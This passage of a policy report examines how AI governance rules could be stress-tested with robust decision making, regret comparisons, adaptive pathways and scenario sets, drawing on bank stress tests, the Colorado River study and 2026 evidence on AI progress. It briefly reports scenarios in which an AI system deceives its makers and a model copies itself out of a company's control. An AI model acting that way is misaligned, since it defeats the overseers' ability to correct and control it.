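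The evidence behind these comparisons is thin. There have been only a handful of crises, and governments or central banks intervened in all of them, so nobody knows how the banks would have fared alone. Nobody can observe the failures that a test prevented either. In 2011, for example, 16 European banks passed with ratios between 5% and 6%, and the European Banking Authority wanted those with large holdings of weak governments' debt to build up their capital. A bank that survived because it did so would look the same as one that was never in danger. Re-running an old test with what happened afterwards, as Frame and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem because it needs only good records.

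Coverage was the gap that reopened most clearly. The EU tested 90 banks in 2011 but only 48, from 15 countries, in 2018. The official minimum size was €30 billion in assets, but the actual cut-off in the euro area was about €100 billion. The auditors found that the sample included no banks from the five countries with the highest shares of bad loans. It also left out banks that were restructuring after state aid, and some of the excluded banks later turned out to be short of capital. Also in 2018, the American law that delayed Silicon Valley Bank's first test came into force.

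## How can a policy be tested when experts disagree about the odds?

Frame and colleagues could find the faults in the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they had decades of records on house prices and mortgage defaults. Searching for a bank's worst plausible scenario also requires long records. Nobody has them for AI, and experts looking at the same few years of progress give very different odds for what comes next.

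Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts disagree about the odds. The Bureau of Reclamation, a US agency that runs the large dams on the Colorado River, attaches no probabilities to the river's future flows because it finds "no scientific consensus" about them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies the same term to AI regulation, where officials also persistently lack information. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments cannot rely on any single forecast of AI progress to 2030.

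The usual way to choose a policy is to agree on a forecast and then pick the policy that does best under it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong under deep uncertainty. Either people never agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or they do agree and the policy fails when the future turns out differently. Opponents can also block a good policy by disputing its forecast without discussing the policy itself.

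In robust decision making, analysts start with a policy, rather than with estimates of the odds, and look for the conditions in which the policy fails. Two legislators who disagree about how likely those conditions are can still agree on what they are.

### From a list of policies to a list of failures

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND, an American research organisation, from the 1990s onwards. Lempert and three co-authors set it out in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* in 2006. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as a cycle of four steps:

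1. The people involved in the decision list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the factors they are unsure about. Analysts build a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs every policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors, and none has a probability.
3. An algorithm looks for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
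4. The group weighs the policies against each other, revises them and starts again.

The imagined reporting law is simple enough to take through these steps by hand. Its threshold starts with a fourfold margin. Suppose legislators are unsure how fast the computation that a dangerous model needs will fall and how long they would take to amend the law. If the need falls by a factor of $f$ each year and an amendment takes $T$ years, the law fails when

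$$f^{\,T} > 4$$

Five values of $f$ and four of $T$ make 20 futures.

| Time to amend | 1.5-fold fall a year | 2-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | works | works | works | works | works |
| 1 year | works | works | works | fails | fails |
| 18 months | works | works | fails | fails | fails |
| 3 years | works | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The law fails in nine futures. A simple rule describes most of them: the computation needed falls at least threefold a year, and an amendment takes at least a year. Nine futures fit this rule, and the law fails in eight of them. Analysts judge such a rule by its coverage, the share of all failures that fit the rule, and its density, the share of futures fitting the rule that are failures. Here both are eight out of nine.

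Real studies may have dozens of uncertain factors, too many for anyone to spot the pattern in a table. One common algorithm, the patient rule induction method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. The analyst stops it while the description of those futures is still short enough to be useful.

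The rule suggests revising the law so that the agency can lower the threshold itself within six months. Only the top row would then apply, and the law would not fail in any of the futures tested. The next round should therefore use harsher ones. A 20-fold yearly fall would make even the revised law fail, because it amounts to a fall of about 4.5 times in six months.

Analysts can automate this search for harsher futures. In a study of climate policy published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures and favoured a combination of the two. For most of the time they were writing up their results, an algorithm searched for a plausible future that would overturn them, and it found none. The search chose scenarios adversarially without a probability model. Robalino and Lempert decided what was plausible by setting a range for each factor and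 requiring the model to reproduce the economic history of the previous 50 years.

### Choosing between policies without odds

Few policies work in every future, so legislators still need a way to compare them. Suppose they are considering a fixed compute threshold, a licence for every developer of powerful models, and monitoring with triggers. The last option means light reporting now, with tougher rules taking effect if agreed indicators pass agreed values.

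The table gives invented costs for each policy in three futures, combining the harm from AI with the burden of the rules. "Cheap diffusion" means that dangerous abilities become cheap and spread widely, and "fast concentrated progress" means that a few firms pull far ahead. The figure in brackets is the policy's regret, which is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that future.

| Policy | Slow progress | Cheap diffusion | Fast concentrated progress | Worst cost | Highest regret |
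|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2 (0) | 10 (5) | 9 (5) | 10 | 5 |
| Licensing | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | 4 (0) | 6 | 4 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 3 (1) | 6 (1) | 5 (1) | 6 | 1 |

If legislators judge by the worst cost, licensing and monitoring tie at 6. If they judge by regret, monitoring wins clearly, although it is not the best policy in any of the three futures. Monitoring is robust, meaning it performs acceptably across many futures.

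Legislators can also work out which odds would justify each choice. Monitoring has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of slow progress is between 25% and 80%, however they divide the rest between the other two futures. Licensing is cheaper below 25%, and the fixed threshold is cheaper above 80%. Two legislators who put the chance of slow progress at 30% and 70% can therefore both vote for monitoring.

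The result depends on the triggers working in time. If the agency reacts late to fast progress, and monitoring therefore costs 9 in that future instead of 5, monitoring's highest regret rises to 5 and licensing becomes the preferred option.

### Agreeing in advance when to change course

Adaptive pathways are a way of planning such triggers. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan made up of actions to take now, signposts to monitor, and triggers, which are the signpost values at which a prepared action begins. Each action has a tipping point, where it no longer meets the plan's goals. A tipping point is the same idea as a rule's breakpoint, and the date it is reached depends on the scenario.

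Haasnoot and colleagues draw the options like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and planners can switch lines at transfer stations. In their example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One of the four replacements lasts only about five years. The other three last a century, except that one of them falls short in one scenario. Even if the dates are only roughly right, a planner can see from the map that the short-lived option might waste money, and which choices would remain afterwards.

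The flood plan for the Thames Estuary, which protects London, was an early use of the approach. England's Environment Agency published it in 2012 and tracks ten indicators, including sea level. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports the first full review. The agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on replacing the barrier from 2050 to 2040, because the replacement has to be working by 2070 and planning and approval take years.

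The review shows that officials can change a plan on schedule without starting again. But sea level rises slowly and is easy to measure, so those officials had decades to spare. For the reporting law, the trigger has to fire while a dangerous model still needs at least $f^{\,T}$ times the threshold, where $f$ is the factor by which that need falls each year and $T$ is the number of years the agency takes to act. If the need falls tenfold a year, the trigger has to fire at about 3.2 times the threshold for an agency that takes six months, and at about 32 times for one that takes 18 months. In the second case, a law that starts with a fourfold margin is already too late.

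A signpost may also become visible only when it is time to act. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this can happen where everyone has a reason to keep information secret. An agency would then have to prepare its responses before it knew which one it needed, and most of that work would be wasted.

Even so, there is a good case for planned revision. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends it as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. But planned revision makes rules less predictable, and American banks have sued the Federal Reserve to get more predictability.

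### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation began a study of whether it could keep doing so until 2060, using robust decision making with RAND's help. They combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the dams would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. A model simulated the dams and reservoirs month by month in each future. A main goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

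Scenario discovery reduced the failures to two conditions. The states on the lower river were in trouble if the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

The group then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. Every year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. If they were too low, the manager started the next measure on the package's list. In futures with a declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between \$5.5 billion and \$7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment cost \$4.75 billion to \$5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

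Bloom extended the work in 2015 and found that no set of triggers was best everywhere. Adding no new measures led to high regret in dry futures and adopting all of them at once led to high regret in wet ones, while triggers avoided both extremes. Bloom also worked backward to find what odds would call for a different plan. If planners thought a severe decline in supply was about 30% likely, even the full list of measures would probably be too little, and they would need bigger changes such as new pricing.

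The dry conditions were plausible. Inflows averaged only 12.9 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). By July 2026 the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since 1963.

The operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) calls them "not robust enough". The Bureau simulated each option for replacing them on 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026), the group behind the modelling software. After four years of talks, the seven states had still not agreed on long-term rules, so the Bureau proposed a ten-year framework under which it would issue new rules about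 every two years. The framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to the states on the lower river. The Bureau warns that even unprecedented cuts may not be enough in critically dry futures.

As intended, the method found the dangerous conditions early and helped rival states agree on what they were. It did not get them to agree on who should use less water. Legislators who test an AI law could likewise agree on the conditions under which it would fail and still do nothing about them.

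### A registry of plans for frontier AI

Mengesha's paper, published in March 2026, applies this way of thinking to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each trigger in these frameworks works inside one company and covers one type of danger. One of Mengesha's examples of what they miss is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Several companies and governments would have to respond without knowing what the others planned.

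Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and a public authority would maintain it. AI companies, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

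The paper describes robust decision making but runs no simulations and tests no policy. It has no model, set of futures or pass mark. Its evidence comes mainly from comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. At least in its minimal version, the registry would be closer to scenario planning than to a stress test. That version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises (role-played crises).

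The filed plans would still be evidence of what developers and officials would do, which a real test would need. Filing could also reveal plans that clash, like those of the 40% of banks in the ECB's reverse stress test that planned to sell assets. Mengesha acknowledges that participants might file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and that companies might try to narrow the library to scenarios that suit them. Bonds would help with the first problem but not the second.

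A computer model of how AI policies work is missing. The LessWrong post proposes building one that could generate tens of thousands of futures, and its writer knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

### Objections

The most common objection is that the results depend on which futures the analysts include. The reporting law failed in 9 of 20 futures, or 45%. Without the column for a tenfold fall, it would have failed in 6 of 16, or 38%. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* makes the same point about the Colorado River, where the range analysts choose for each factor, and whether they let the factors vary together, can change which policies look most robust. When the Bureau published its draft options in January 2026, some experts objected that its flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change, according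 to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026).

The best reply is to report the conditions under which a policy fails, instead of the share of futures in which it fails. The reporting law fails when $f^{\,T}$ is above 4, whichever futures are in the table. But this works only for factors in the model. If nobody thought to include developers moving abroad, the test would not show when that makes the law fail.

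Another objection is that rules based on the worst case can be paralysing. If we add a fourth future to the cost table, a catastrophe that costs 20 under all three policies, the policies tie under the worst-cost rule. Monitoring still wins under the regret rule, because the new future adds no regret to any policy. But if we also add a moratorium on powerful models, which costs 12 in each of the three original futures and 5 in the catastrophe, the moratorium wins under both rules, however unlikely the catastrophe is.

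Analysts often avoid this with a softer rule, choosing the policy whose regret stays below a set level in the most futures. They can also calculate how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a policy. Compared with monitoring, the moratorium saves 15 in the catastrophe and costs 6 to 9 more otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 29% to 38%, depending on which of the other futures is likely. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 instead of 20, a chance of less than 1% is enough. People who disagree about AI catastrophe would still disagree about the moratorium, but they would at least know to argue about the chance of the catastrophe and its cost.

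Adding an option that nobody wants can change how regret ranks the others. Suppose legislators add an emergency shutdown to the original table, with costs of 12, 12 and 0. Its highest regret is 10, the worst of all the options. But because the shutdown does so well under fast concentrated progress, monitoring's highest regret rises to 5 while licensing's stays at 4, so licensing now ranks first. Before calculating regret, legislators should therefore remove any options they would never adopt.

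The hardest objection to answer is that simple models mislead. RAND faced this objection to its combat simulations in 1982, during a British fleet's two-month voyage to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, and the sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model's predictions.

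Lempert and colleagues reply that such a model shows what follows from each set of assumptions, which can improve a decision even if no single run is a good forecast. That is fair, but anything the model leaves out is missing from every run. Robalino and Lempert could at least discard any version of their model that failed to reproduce 50 years of history, but AI has no comparable record. A model of an AI law may also leave out how companies would game the law. If several organisations adapted the same model, they would all have the same gaps, much as banks do when they copy the regulator's model.

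A failure found in a simple model is therefore better evidence than a pass. Legislators can follow the steps that led to a failure and judge whether those steps make sense, as with the reporting law. A pass may only mean that the model left out what would have gone wrong.

Evidence that the planning methods work is also limited. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that following one plan over time proves little unless a competing plan runs in parallel, which is impossible in a single place such as the Thames estuary. They tried their method on a plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands and concluded only that it was worth testing further.

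## Which AI futures are severe but plausible?

A robust policy has to perform acceptably across many futures, so someone has to decide which futures to test it against. The Federal Reserve can defend a scenario with 10% unemployment because unemployment has reached 10% before. Full automation of AI research has no precedent, and neither does a long halt in AI progress after gains as fast as the recent ones. People testing AI rules therefore have to judge plausibility from published scenarios, measurements of progress, and forecasts that changed a lot during 2026.

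### The dimensions that matter to rules

A tester needs to consider only the differences between AI trajectories that can remove a condition some governance rule depends on, and the table lists seven. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Internal use means a developer runs a model inside the company without releasing it.

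| Dimension | How far it can vary | Rules at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | From a plateau to several years' progress in a few months | Any rule that takes years to amend |
| Cost of reproducing a capability | From the richest companies only to a small laboratory a year later | Compute thresholds |
| Public release or internal use | From selling the best models to keeping them for the developer's own work | Tests before release, and incident reports from users |
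| Open weights | From none near the frontier to nearly all | Emergency powers to switch a system off |
| Number of developers | From one or two to hundreds | Licensing if there are many, safety frameworks if rivals are close |
| AI's part in AI research | From coding assistant to replacement for human researchers | Rules that assume people will notice a dangerous change |
| What governments do | From agreed international limits to a race | Every rule that needs enforcement or foreign cooperation |

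Even two settings for each of the seven dimensions would give 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations. Many of them are unlikely, because the dimensions are correlated. If a capability becomes cheap to reproduce, more developers will have it, and one of them will probably publish the weights. If AI does most of a company's research, the company has a reason to keep its best model to itself.

The last dimension is awkward because the rule being tested is itself a government action. A bank's capital has little effect on the chance of a recession, but a law that slows developers changes the trajectory of AI. A tester should therefore describe what happens with the law in force, including how developers respond to it.

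### How the published scenarios were built

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built five scenarios mainly from two of these dimensions: whether progress is gradual or fast because AI automates research, and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread across competitors. Each scenario has two endings, for ten futures in all.

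CFG's slow scenario, Plateau, shows that slow progress can still be severe. AI companies run out of good training data, investment dries up, and developers turn to small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops. In one ending, people adapt and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, a last enormous training run succeeds in 2027, and a rival publishes the weights of a similar model with safeguards against misuse. A research collective breaks the safeguards that December, and ransomware attacks on shops, logistics networks and city governments follow. The United States, the EU and China ban open publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations only after the attacks, when nobody can take the weights back.

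AI 2027, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single path almost month by month. A leading American company automates its coding and then its research, and each AI system helps build the next until one deceives its makers. There are two endings, one in which the company slows down to regain control and one in which it races on. This much detail makes the story unlikely to come true exactly as written, but it also lets anyone check its numbers against events.

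In 2023, the British Government Office for Science first published its AI scenarios for 2030. It built five futures, including one called "AI Disappoints", from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four futures in 2026, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

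| Scenario set | How it was built | Slow future | What the method leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Two main axes, with two endings for each scenario | Plateau | Internal use and open weights as separate axes |
| AI 2027 | One detailed path with two endings | None | Slow progress, and a crowded field of developers |
| UK government | Five uncertainties combined into five futures | AI Disappoints | AI's part in AI research as a separate uncertainty |
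| OECD | Four speeds of progress | Stalls, slows | Ownership, open weights and government action |

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society at the pace at which people and organisations can adopt it, rather than the pace of laboratory progress. Adoption took decades for electricity and other general technologies. They think most harm arises where people use AI, so governments should concentrate on making institutions resilient. CFG disagrees because it thinks that existing AI abilities are already enough to transform society, and that there is no business-as-usual future.

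A rule can fail in either future, so a tester doesn't have to settle that dispute. A law that covers only the developers of the largest models does little about a hospital that uses a small model badly. A forecast of rapid progress can still include slow adoption in some areas. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, extends current growth to 2030 and still forecasts that physical parts of science will advance proportionally less than digital ones.

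The published scenario sets are limited as stress tests because their writers chose varied and instructive futures, which suits scenario planning, and did not search for the future that would do the most damage to a particular rule. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, gives a reason to search in more than one direction. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies helps against terrorists but makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Distributing models widely does the reverse. A rule that passes every misuse scenario may therefore fail one about concentrated power. Similarly, stress-testing two firms with opposite bets on interest rates requires opposite market shocks.

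The essay also describes a "hot mess", in which many small causes lead to a bad outcome. Its writer thinks a bad outcome would most likely take this form. Scenario writers tend to build their scenarios around a central event, but a hot mess would be a hard test for incident reporting, since each failure might look too minor to report.

### Evidence on speed

Since February 2026, OpenAI's language models have been getting better at predicting text about seven times as fast as before. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this loss for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates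 AI models, fits two straight lines to the 13 models, which go back to 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

The jump may be a one-time catch-up rather than a lasting change of pace. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, progress should slow when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text.

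Mowshowitz also points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The gains came from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure. After the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Progress on one measure can therefore plateau while overall capabilities keep improving.

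Pachocki wants developers to use loss in setting shared limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. In December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit based on loss alone would have registered almost no change during the three years in which reasoning models arrived.

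Evidence about AI's part in AI research is just as mixed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by OpenAI's November follow-up, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

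METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, where length is the time people need to do the task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length has been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. At that rate, a model that can do a task of one working day would manage an eight-day task a year later. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's report on these tests is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

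Those results leave two futures open. In one, training keeps improving AI at work a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, while people still decide which research is worth doing. In the other, AI's judgement about research also improves, but later. A plateau beginning in 2026, as in CFG's scenario, no longer fits the evidence, but a later one still could, so a tester should change the scenario's dates rather than discard it.

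### Evidence on cost and spread

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did so for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. The decline is 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

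Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites research that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A harmful use of AI that costs \$1 million in computing today would cost \$40,000 after two years at 5-fold a year, and about \$5,900 at 13-fold. At either rate, a criminal group could then afford what only a large organisation can afford now.

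These are the costs of running models, so a tester should not use them as training costs. If a legislator put 13 into the imagined reporting law's formula, the fourfold margin would disappear after ln 4 / ln 13 ≈ 0.54 years, or six and a half months. That figure would be meaningless because the law counts the operations used in training. Running costs also fall when chips get cheaper, competition cuts prices, or developers use large models to train small ones.

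The spread of open models is more relevant to the law. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. If dangerous abilities followed the same pattern, a rule that works only while few people have them would be effective for about a year. But general tests may be a poor guide to how dangerous abilities spread, and the lag can change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before.

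The same report found that in March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 points behind the leader. Under the usual chess-style rating formula, people would prefer the leading model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time, which is a narrow lead. A scenario with six or more capable developers in two rival countries is therefore close to the present. A scenario in which a single company pulls away needs more defending, and the argument for it is that AI may already be speeding up AI research.

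### How fast forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project regularly revises its forecasts and explains each change, so its record shows how quickly the range of plausible forecasts can change. Its forecasts use two milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

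| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Progress on AI 2027's numerical predictions is running at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moves the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | The estimate of AI 2027's pace rises to about 75% |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
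| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

The reasons for the revisions are as informative as the dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) got 58–66% when they averaged by type of prediction, and 75–84% when they averaged over individual predictions. In April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) based their revision partly on new measurements. But Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the Automated Coder milestone requires, cutting the length of task it would need to handle from three years to one because one new model was so impressive. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concluded that it was unclear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would.

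In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to rethink their forecasts within days, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times, presumably because 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74. At that speed, a year brings about 20 months of ordinary progress. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

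A tester who used that model in August and ruled out any future with a chance below 5% would have excluded the one that METR's estimate suggested three months later. That estimate is uncertain. The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 times at the top. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the number that changed the forecasts most. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

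### Can disagreement among experts replace a historical record?

The spread of expert opinion gives a tester a minimum range of futures to cover. If some well-informed people expect AI to replace the best researchers in 2027 and others expect society to absorb AI over decades, a test that leaves out either future is hard to defend. Experts can also give reasons for their views, which a statistical record doesn't contain.

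But a spread of opinions is much weaker evidence than a spread of events. Experts look at the same few measurements, so they can all be wrong together. Lifland and colleagues used half a dozen methods in November, and most pointed to 2027, with the latest date in mid-2028. Several started from Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate for Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People may also agree more closely after a striking report even though the future is no more certain.

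The best-informed people often work for the developers that a rule would bind. Their employers decide what to publish and, as with the METR study, what to redact. Banks also know more about their own loans than regulators do, but the Federal Reserve can demand the data.

A better way to use expert disagreement is to take the most extreme forecasts and add a margin, as the Federal Reserve does when its stress scenarios raise the VIX by at least 10 points even if it is already very high. In 2026, Kokotajlo's date for one milestone moved by more than a year within about three months, which suggests how wide the margin should be. A legislature that needs 18 months to amend a law should test it on milestones that come at least a year earlier than the boldest expert expects, and on progress slower than the sceptics expect.

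A tester can also ask whether a future has a precursor, meaning that something like it has already happened on a smaller scale or in one company. This is the nearest substitute for the recessions behind the bank scenarios. Four trajectories have one:

- **Hidden acceleration.** One or two companies automate their research and keep the best models for themselves. The precursors are METR's estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI's research agents. Tests that a law requires only before public release would come too late.
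- **Cheap spread.** Dangerous abilities reach open models and small developers within about a year. The precursors are falling running costs and the short lag of open models. An agency would have to watch hundreds of developers, and no one could recall a published model.
- **Stall, then jump.** Progress seems to stop for two or three years and then leaps ahead. OpenAI's pretraining did this between 2023 and 2026, though its models kept improving by other means. Legislators might relax the rules during the stall, which would make AI rules procyclical.
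- **Slow frontier, wide use.** The best models improve little while millions of organisations adopt them. METR's results on judgement are a partial precursor. Most harm would come from users whom a law on large developers doesn't cover, and the burden of that law would bring few benefits.

Running each of these once with cooperating governments and once with competing ones gives eight cases, which a small team could manage. The hidden acceleration is the most severe scenario for most of the common rules, but the public evidence for it is the hardest to check. It also might not stay in one country. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for such a system, and perhaps its weights. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so testing a strong law would require a different trajectory from testing a weak one.

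### The AI shocks in financial regulators' drills

Financial regulators have started with a narrower AI future, a wave of cyberattacks on banks. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors discussed it at a meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, but no date was announced, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Sellers (2026) went further in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, writing that ministers had signed off on the drills.

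The official communiqué is more cautious. Ministers discussed how the most advanced AI models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness, according to the text quoted in *G7*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. Radiocor concludes that this only partly confirms the plan for drills. The G7 can build on a recent exercise, which its cyber experts completed on 18 May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). In Sweden, the financial regulator has begun a closer review of how banks and insurers protect themselves, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026).

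In January 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms behave, to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be better prepared for a market shock caused by AI.

A cyberattack is a sensible place to start because it has many precursors and banks and regulators already know how to rehearse for one. A collapse in AI investment would also fit existing tests fairly easily. In one ending of CFG's Plateau, AI shares plunge after a huge training run disappoints, and the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario already includes a 58% fall in share prices. Other AI shocks would be harder to include, particularly in the American test, because the Federal Reserve now considers only risks that already stand out.

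Tabletop exercises test how well people coordinate, usually without a pass mark. The G7 drills would test financial authorities and banks, whose AI suppliers mostly answer to other regulators. The drills could still be useful for AI rules, depending on which model the attackers use. If a company hosts the model, officials have to find out who can order it to cut the attackers off, whereas no company can cut off attackers who run an open-weight model themselves.

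## What have tests of AI policies found so far?

Since 2024, a few researchers and think tanks have tested AI policies, mostly with written scenarios or role-play rather than computer simulations. Their tests differ most in what a policy has to do to pass.

### Writing a future in which the policy helps

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes the easiest test to pass. A policy's proposer writes a plausible, concrete scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, with every actor already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. If nobody can write such a scenario, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

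The group describes six kinds of flaw that this exercise can reveal. Several of its examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can.

| Flaw | Example | Problem that appears in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Empty appeal to good values | "Democratic, multinational" development of AGI | The proposer has not worked out what this would look like in practice |
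| Bad analogy | Retraining displaced workers, as after earlier automation | AI can take the new jobs too |
| Unexamined goal | Beating China to AGI | The winner has no plan for the year before China catches up |
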